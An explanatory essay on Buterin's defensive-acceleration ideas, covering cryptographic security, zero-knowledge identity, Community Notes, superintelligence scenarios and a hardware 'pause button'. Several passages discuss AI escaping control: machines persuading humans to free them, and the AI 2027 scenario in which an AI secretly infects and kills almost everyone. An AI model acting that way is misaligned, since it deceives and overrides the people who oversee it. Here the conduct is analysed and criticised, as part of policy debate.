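Buterin concedes that computer security is generally terrible but thinks people overlook its progress. Anyone who could hack the right wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has not been stolen in over a decade. He credits the separate secure chips now in phones, which can protect secrets even if an attacker controls the rest of the device, and browsers that keep web applications away from a user's other files. He also credits GrapheneOS for phones and Qubes for desktop computers, which are operating systems designed to limit the damage from a break-in.

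He also wants wallets to explain what users are signing and to warn them about scams, features he places between cyber and info defense. A later theft supports his case. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit without breaking any cryptography. They tampered with the web page where staff approved transfers, so the staff signed something different from what they saw.

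Buterin takes his larger hope from the economist David Friedman, who predicted that surveillance would spread in the physical world while cryptography kept the online world private. Buterin admits that this is far from guaranteed. The fight against spam has left a few large providers in control of email, and many websites block anonymous visitors. He wants blockchains to give people shared records and money without a central operator. He also wants zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, to keep out bots without identifying anyone.

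His example is a citizen who proves that she holds a passport without showing who she is. The passport's chip stores her personal data, *m*, and a digital signature, *σ*, that only her government can make but that anyone can check with the government's public key. The essay gives only the idea, but a typical design for an online poll works like this:

1. Her phone combines a secret number *k*, linked to her passport, with the name of the poll, *e*. It puts them through a hash function *H*, which scrambles its input irreversibly, and obtains a tag *t* = *H*(*k*, *e*).
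2. The phone creates a proof that she knows some *m*, *σ* and *k* for which the signature is valid, the passport is from the right country, *k* belongs to that passport and the tag is correct.
3. The website checks the proof and rejects it if the tag has already appeared.

If a citizen tries to vote twice in the same poll, her phone produces the same tag both times and the website rejects the second vote. Her tag in another poll will look unrelated, so nobody can track her from one poll to the next. Whoever runs the website can tell only that one more citizen has voted.

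If the phone computes *k* from the passport data, the government, which has the same data, can compute every citizen's tag and find out who voted. This would expose her to the authority Buterin fears most. A better design lets her choose *k* and register a scrambled version once, so that the government can see only that she registered. Buterin later warned in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) that if everyone gets exactly one such identity, people can no longer keep separate pseudonyms, and a government or employer could force them to reveal their secret. He now prefers several overlapping forms of identification.

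### Doubts about the cryptography

All of this assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. Much of today's cryptography relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers (RSA) or on elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break both. Many of the replacements use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where it is hard to find the point closest to a given position.

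On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results by an unreleased AI model, including a new attack on some lattice problems. The company said the results have no practical effect on today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Two days later, US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affect some cryptography already in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. It also told them to remove several unapproved methods that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, though it didn't say that anyone had broken them.

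Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still recommended switching quickly.

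On 6 December Buterin wrote that the cryptography behind two parts of Ethereum was "no longer comfortably safe". The two parts are the signatures of validators, the computers that approve new blocks, and the network's commitments to large batches of data. Both use an elliptic curve called BLS12-381, which he thought a nation-state might be able to break. Torpey (2026), in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'*, notes that Buterin relied on rumors from people who had been right before, not on a published attack.

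The same day, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, warned about another curve, BN254. Tornado Cash, a service that mixes deposits so that outsiders can't trace withdrawals, uses this curve in its zero-knowledge proofs. Users withdrew more than 5,000 ether, worth about $7.4 million, from Tornado Cash's two largest pools within about three hours. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation considered the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets safe. Charles Guillemet, the technology chief of the wallet maker Ledger, thought it legitimate to warn users but complained that the warning named "no attack, no cost, no security level".

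If the curve is weak, zero-knowledge proofs could be forged but would still protect users' privacy. Torpey explains that the warning about Tornado Cash concerned the checks on withdrawals, not the privacy of its users. A thief could forge a proof and take other people's deposits, but would not learn who made them. In the passport example, a forger could invent citizens and flood the poll, but honest voters would stay anonymous. Encrypted messages are more exposed, because spies can store them now and read them once they can break the encryption.

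Buterin warned in October that AI could weaken cryptography, and EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum's Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan* (2026) reports that he supported signatures built only on hash functions while remaining open to lattices. By December, Ethereum developers had already spent five weeks reworking their plans to switch to hash-based signatures as soon as practical. Hash functions are a cautious choice because they don't depend on the special structure of curves or lattices, which an attacker could exploit.

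These events are evidence against treating any one cryptographic method as permanent. They are weaker evidence against cryptography as a defense, provided that people can replace a weak part before someone exploits it. Replacing it is harder in a network where nobody can order everyone to upgrade. The foundation is putting its money and staff into the change, even if that leaves less for other projects. This helps, but it also shows how much a decentralized network can depend on one organization in an emergency.

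The secrecy is awkward for Buterin as well. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that those who know the details have had to promise not to disclose them. There is a good reason for this, since publishing an attack before people can protect themselves would help thieves. But the secrecy leaves the builders of an open network guessing at what a few companies and agencies know, much as OpenAI's employees had to guess at the board's reasons.

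### AI on the defenders' side

Buterin still thinks AI can help defenders more than attackers in software. He made the case in "A shallow dive into formal verification" (18 May 2026), which *AI + Formal Verification* summarizes. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The programmer writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. Writing such proofs used to take specialists so long that it was impractical for most projects. If AI writes both the code and the proof, developers can have very fast programs without trusting the AI, because the checker will reject a faulty proof.

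A proof can rule out a whole class of errors at once, while an attacker has to find them one by one. Buterin acknowledges that proving one layer of a system correct doesn't secure the rest, according to Particle.news' *Buterin Says AI-Assisted Formal Verification Could Be Software's Final Form*. The December warnings point to another limit. Lean can confirm that a program uses an elliptic curve exactly as specified, but the proof assumes that the curve is hard to break.

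Defenders can also put several barriers in an attacker's way. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates what happens if AI makes huge numbers of independent attacks possible. Suppose a target has *n* defenses, each of which fails with probability *p*, and faces *N* attacks. The chance that at least one attack gets through all the defenses is

$$L = 1-(1-p^n)^N$$

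Ten layers of weak defense that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach from five attacks at about one in a thousand. Twenty-seven such layers do the same against five million attacks. Defenders therefore need to add only a few layers each time the number of attacks grows tenfold.

The defenses hold up less well if attackers learn. If each defense stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, all 27 fall after about 36 failed attempts on average, unless somebody notices. Lohn finds that detection can prevent this. With 15 defenses that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of catching each attempt, there is less than a 5% chance that any of 100,000 learning attackers succeeds. But the layers have to be independent, because if they all use the same elliptic curve, breaking it may open them all at once.

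AI developers can also give defenders a head start by controlling access to their models, a strategy called differential access. They would release low-risk tools to everyone, riskier ones to vetted security researchers and software suppliers, and the most dangerous to a few trusted organizations. Defenders could then use an AI model to find flaws in widely used software and help repair them before criminals had anything comparable. Such a delay favors defense in Clancy's model, but someone has to choose which defenders get access. Small hospitals and schools, which often lack the staff to handle such tools safely, would have to rely on protection that others build.

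### Agreement across opposing camps

Buterin's favorite example of info defense is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each proposed note, but the most popular note doesn't necessarily win. The software looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

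$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i_u* is how generously the user rates notes, and *f_u* and *f_n* are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of opinion. The software infers these positions from past ratings, so nobody has to label users as left or right. The remaining term, *i_n*, is the note's appeal beyond users who share its position, and it generally has to reach 0.40 for the note to appear.

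Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp, with *f_u* = 1, and 20 to the other, with *f_u* = −1. All are equally generous, and the average rating is 0.2. The table compares a partisan note with a neutral one.

| | Partisan note | Neutral note |
|---|---|---|
| Larger camp finds it helpful | 90% | 65% |
| Smaller camp finds it helpful | 10% | 65% |
| Helpful votes out of 100 | 74 | 65 |
| Position of the note, *f_n* | 0.40 | 0 |
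| Appeal beyond its camp, *i_n* | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The partisan note would win an ordinary vote, but Community Notes shows only the neutral one. The larger camp cannot get its note shown by recruiting more members, because the formula attributes their high ratings to their opinions rather than to the note's quality.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of notes on about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed them. It compares each post that received a visible note with a weighted mix of posts that didn't, chosen so that both had spread in the same way beforehand. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by 44%. But over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only about 12%, because most of the spreading had happened before the note appeared. Community Notes also does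 little where opposing camps share no view of the facts, since no note can then get support from both.

X owns Community Notes and could change it or shut it down, but X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation and check the result for tampering. That makes Community Notes more compatible with d/acc than Starlink is. Buterin would like browsers to include something similar for the whole internet.

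He also recommends prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price of a bet gives an estimate of the event's probability. During the OpenAI dispute, he found the market on Sam Altman's future a useful guide to which news mattered. He admits that such markets are often flawed and that few people trade on obscure questions, a gap he thinks AI traders could fill. The markets also need questions with definite answers, which makes them less useful against the many misleading posts that use true facts to give a false impression.

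Buterin accepts that critics could accuse him of "shoehorning" some of these tools into the category of defense. Pol.is, for example, groups people by how they vote on short statements and highlights the statements that different groups support. It helps well-meaning people find common ground, though there may be no attacker. He describes this as accelerating democracy and sees blockchain communities as a good place to test it. Ethereum's Carbonvote polls helped developers judge opinion on disputed changes in 2016 and 2017, but they weighted votes by how much ether people held, so a few wealthy holders dominated the results. Buterin suggests combining several signs of membership, such as attending events and contributing to the software, to give the rest of the community a larger say.

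## What the essay proposes for superintelligence

Buterin admits that cleaner air, safer phones and better public debate do not yet deal with "the big elephant in the room", superintelligent AI. He considers three ways to deal with it: a single worldwide project, a balance between many AIs, and a merger of people with machines. He wants to do more than prevent extinction, because he also worries about what would happen to the people who survive.

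### Life as a pet

Buterin asked people to name a future with superintelligent AI, fictional or not, that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, an interstellar civilization in a series of novels by Iain Banks, where humans live alongside superintelligent AIs called Minds. The humans are comfortable and could live forever, but most choose to die after about 400 years, apparently out of boredom.

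Buterin objects that the Minds, the superintelligent AIs in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, run everything. Even the human heroes usually turn out to be working for one. Zakalwe is a rare exception, who matters because he can do immoral things that the Minds don't want to do. Buterin concludes that humans could hardly be "anything other than pets" in a world dominated by friendly superintelligences.

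Some people would not mind living as the pets of a superintelligent AI. Buterin quotes the writer Gavin Leech, who repeats the complaint that the humans in Iain Banks's Culture novels "need to be needed". Leech thinks only a few people need this enough to give up the comforts. A better reason to worry is that humans kept as pets would depend on the AI's goodwill and could do nothing if they lost it.

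In Star Trek, by contrast, ordinary humans give the orders and very capable computers obey. Buterin doubts that this could last more than a decade or so, after which the computers would fly the ships themselves, without hallways or artificial gravity. He argues that civilizations that insisted on human control would lose to those that didn't, because the humans would be slower and know less than their machines. The machines might also persuade people to free them. Buterin compares this to an adult who is the legal slave of an eight-year-old child and who, given enough time to talk, could probably persuade the child to sign a paper setting the adult free.

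The adult in this story wants to be free. A machine without that wish would have no reason to persuade anyone, so the comparison relies on the same uncertain premise about AI goals as the argument for extinction. The point about competition is stronger because it applies even to perfectly obedient machines. But governments sometimes ban something profitable, as they did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so human control may be possible even though it would mean giving up an advantage.

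### One project for the world

Many people who worry about AI want a single, carefully governed organization to build it. Buterin mentions a proposal for a "multinational AGI consortium", or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Buterin thinks a successful consortium would naturally turn into a minimal world government. A related idea is the "pivotal act", in which an AI does one thing that permanently makes the world easier to defend and then leaves humans in charge.

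Buterin's main objection is that nobody trusts any particular organization with so much power. In polls on three platforms, he asked whether people would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years for everyone or let one group, either a corporation, a government or a multinational body, monopolize it with a ten-year head start. In each of the nine polls, most respondents chose the delay, by at least two to one in seven of them.

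If each poll had been a coin toss, delay would have won all nine only once in 512 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Bias is likelier, because people who answer polls by a founder of Ethereum probably distrust central authority more than most, and repeating the question nine times doesn't correct for that. The polls suggest that this group dislikes monopoly whoever the monopolist is, but they are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

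The respondents also had only two options, so they couldn't choose competition between many companies or development under strict public control. They weren't told who would enforce a worldwide delay, though an agency able to stop every laboratory would have much of the power that they refused to give a monopolist. Early in the essay, the polls lead Buterin to worry that people underestimate the harm of delay, but later he treats them as a guide for regulators.

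Buterin then asks whether the public might prefer an agreement that bans extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, and requires developers to publish all other models as open source. Such an agreement would remove much of the profit motive and give everyone equal access. The proposal is far more drastic than anything else in the essay, which begins by warning against slowing technology down.

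### Many AIs and a balance of power

Opponents of a single project tend to prefer what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, a world of many AIs with many owners, none much stronger than the rest. He finds the idea attractive but doubts that such a balance would be stable, because he has seen how much work it takes to maintain one in Ethereum. The network's computers can run any of several competing programs, so a fault in one need not bring down the whole network. One of these programs, Prysm, once had a share of more than 70%, which fell below 45% only because people in the community campaigned for the alternatives.

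Superintelligent AIs might be harder to balance because they could improve themselves. Buterin expects the strongest to pull ahead quickly, after which nobody could restore the balance. Whether this would happen depends on how progress changes as an AI gets better. A simple model makes an AI's capability *C* grow at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=kC^p$$

where *k* is a constant and *p* measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. Suppose that one AI starts 10% ahead of its rival. The table gives its lead at the moment when the rival has become ten times as capable as it was at the start.

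| Value of *p* | Percentage growth over time | Leader compared with rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | slows down | 3% ahead |
| 1 | stays the same | 10% ahead |
| 2 | speeds up | 11 times as capable |

Buterin's fear therefore requires *p* to be greater than 1, at least for a while. Nobody has pulled ahead like that so far. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Hedlin (2026) cites this estimate in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* and adds that the general gap is narrowing.

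This is encouraging for polytheism, but the trailing developers get some help from the leading ones. A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, as long as the stronger model is on sale. A company that kept its best AI to itself would end that help. Even a stable balance between superintelligences wouldn't satisfy Buterin, because humans could still end up as the pets of many AIs instead of one.

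### Merging with AI

Buterin favors developing AI as an extension of people. He starts with existing tools. Most image generators take one instruction and do the rest alone, whereas an AI version of Photoshop lets an artist and the software improve a picture together. He also likes the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI's work, such as making plans and carrying them out, among separate components with human feedback between them.

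Buterin doesn't think such tools will be enough. He argues that unless a world government can stop every small group with a few graphics processors, someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, too fast for anyone using a keyboard to keep up. The next step would be brain-computer interfaces, which he expects to cut the time it takes people and machines to communicate from seconds to milliseconds. Later, biology might improve the brain itself. Eventually, people might upload their minds to computers and protect themselves by keeping backups.

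Buterin's own argument against Star Trek counts against merging humans with AI. Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 hours. An AI a thousand times faster would finish it in one hour. If a human brain still did 1% of the work, that part would take ten hours, and the whole project about eleven. A faster connection to the brain would save time between steps but wouldn't make the brain think faster. In a competitive world, people who let their AI work alone would beat those who had merged with theirs.

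An uploaded mind could escape this problem by running at computer speed. But its owner could gain a further advantage by deleting whatever slowed it down, such as boredom, doubt or affection for slower people. Competition might then leave little that anyone would recognize as human. Rules could prevent this, but if humanity can enforce them, it might also be able to keep Star Trek's captains in charge. Merging could at most make human control easier to maintain, and that control would still need protection from competition.

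Buterin also makes a stronger argument, based on safety. If people give feedback at every step, developers have less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI, and the AI is less likely to do something that nobody wanted. A society that cares about safety might accept the extra ten hours in the example for that protection.

The medical rule "first, do no harm" suggests a different objection. A paralyzed patient may gain enough from a brain implant to justify surgery, but healthy people who merge would be accepting changes they may be unable to reverse. If an implant subtly altered someone's values, other people might notice first. Buterin acknowledges that the technology is irreversible, could favor the powerful and involves "literally reading and writing to people's minds". He therefore wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work instead of private companies.

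Buterin's last argument for this route is political. Like the rest of d/acc, the route gives developers something to build, and he thinks this could compete with e/acc's message that they are already heroes. It might well win over more engineers, but it doesn't stop the dangerous work.

### Liability and a pause button

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, an English version of his January 2025 follow-up, Buterin (2025) calls the AI safety community's reply the most compelling criticism of the essay. These critics argue that people could concentrate on building good things if they had fifty years to prepare, but that with perhaps three years until AGI and another three until superintelligence, they also have to slow down the dangerous things. Buterin concedes that in 2023 he offered no specific way to do this.

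Buterin remains wary of ordinary regulation because it adapts badly to new technology. A California bill, SB-1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but DeepSeek v3, a strong Chinese model, reportedly cost only about $6 million. He also considers armed forces the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

Buterin's preferred measure is legal liability, which lets victims sue whoever harmed them. Making users liable would encourage them to choose AI that acts as "a mechanical suit" for the mind instead of an independent agent. Since some users are poor or anonymous, he would extend liability to the companies that build models or offer them to the public. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and does serious damage with it, which would give hospitals, laboratories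 and other owners a reason to improve their defenses. Liability suits accidents small enough for companies to compensate the victims, but it is a weak deterrent against extinction, because no one would survive to sue and a company can't pay more than it owns.

If liability isn't enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause" that cuts the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. It could work like this:

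1. Manufacturers put a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Each week the hardware needs digital signatures from three major international bodies to keep running. At least one of the three must have no military ties.
3. The same signatures work for every machine, so the three bodies can't allow one country's machines to run and switch off another's.

This is much closer to Buterin's principles than a single AI project, since the signers can stop everyone but can't favor anyone. They would still have a lot of power, because all three have to sign and any one of them could threaten to halt the world's data centers until it got what it wanted. Coinlive also reports that a reader thought the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. He sees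 the pause as temporary, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

In July 2025, Buterin revisited how well defenses would hold in a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues. In its darker ending, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens in 2030 and then kills them. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the story becomes almost omnipotent while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He argued that a civilization with the advanced medicine the scenario describes could also have much better air filters and virus detectors. He also concluded that if the rest of the world can defend itself, there is less reason to rush to put one trusted leader ahead of everyone else.

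His objection works against the claim that defense is hopeless, but an attacker could strike before the defenses are in place. The discoveries behind a better filter are of no use until the filter is installed, and refitting the world's buildings takes years.

### The dispute over Plan C

Buterin's most recent essay on these questions is a reply to Alexander, who had criticized an idea he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Its supporters want companies that take the dangers of AI seriously to stop developing it, and their employees to quit, even if rivals carry on.

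*Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alexander's case, which starts from two plans. Plan A is a global pause, which Alexander considers the best outcome and worth working for. But he thinks it probably won't happen, which would leave everyone with Plan C, where much depends on how careful the leading companies are. If the most careful people have all left by then, the careless ones will build superintelligence. Alexander therefore argues that SURA sacrifices Plan C for a better chance at Plan A, and he doubts that it even improves that chance. Mowshowitz disagrees with much of this but accepts that a large share of the hope for a good outcome lies in Plan C.

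Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes Plan C in four steps:

1. Companies that care about alignment, meaning AI that shares human values, race to widen their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

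Buterin's objection draws on Alexander's own earlier writing, which praised "asymmetric" weapons, meaning methods that work better for people who are right. Honest argument is asymmetric because evidence favors the truth, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people. Racing to build superintelligence first is also symmetric, because anyone who feels virtuous can do it. Buterin therefore sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalist calls for America to dominate AI, though he grants that Plan C's supporters are trying hard to do right.

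EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his further argument that if several companies follow Plan C, each will see the others' speed as a threat, and the plan will produce the race it was meant to win. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds his complaint that plans to share the wealth from AI mostly cover one country's citizens and give the rest of the world no enforceable claim.

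Alexander answered that his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies. He rejects surrender by one side when bargaining fails. He says he opposes war but wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert. Pace (2026) quotes this reply at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* but prefers a different comparison. If drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first and restore democracy afterward, Pace argues that the government should arrest both groups.

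Which comparison fits depends on how much the danger varies with the builder, since an AI company, unlike Ukraine's army, might endanger the whole world by winning. Suppose a careless company's superintelligence would have a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If a careful company could reduce that to 10%, Alexander has a strong reason to want it in front. If it could only reduce the risk to 45%, the added safety could easily be worth less than the time lost by racing.

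The third step also has a practical problem. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique of one of the companies Plan C might rely on, CA23 (2026) predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to spend on safety. That is very little time to solve a problem researchers have worked on for many years.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise between the two positions. A company could stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume training if no one else paused. It would keep its experts, so the fallback would remain available, and rivals would have evidence that it was serious. The company would lose some of its lead, but a lead of only a few weeks would be little advantage to begin with.

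### What Buterin kept and what he changed

Buterin's distrust of small groups has hardly changed since 2023. He makes the same complaint about Plan C that he made about OpenAI's board and the MAGIC consortium, and he still wants many people to have defensive tools. In 2025 he also repeated his proposal that humans merge with AI, starting with AI as a tool and moving toward close integration with the brain.

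Buterin has changed his mind most about slowing AI development. In 2023 he was uneasy about delaying even one sector. By 2025 he had designed a way to switch off most of the world's AI hardware. In 2026, according to EconoTimes, he said that people who think their work is too dangerous could reasonably quit and speak out, leave quietly, or do work of purely social benefit.

Buterin has also become more favorable to a balance of many AIs. The 2023 essay mostly explains why such a balance wouldn't last, whereas the new one defends open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere as a check on a few closed companies. This defense is hard to reconcile with the pause button, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a limit on industrial hardware wouldn't affect copies that run on ordinary computers. Buterin also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would split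 a model's weights between several jurisdictions so that no single organization holds them all. Anyone can download all the weights of an open model, so the sandbox seems to be meant for a more dangerous class of AI. Somebody would then have to decide when a model has become too dangerous to publish.
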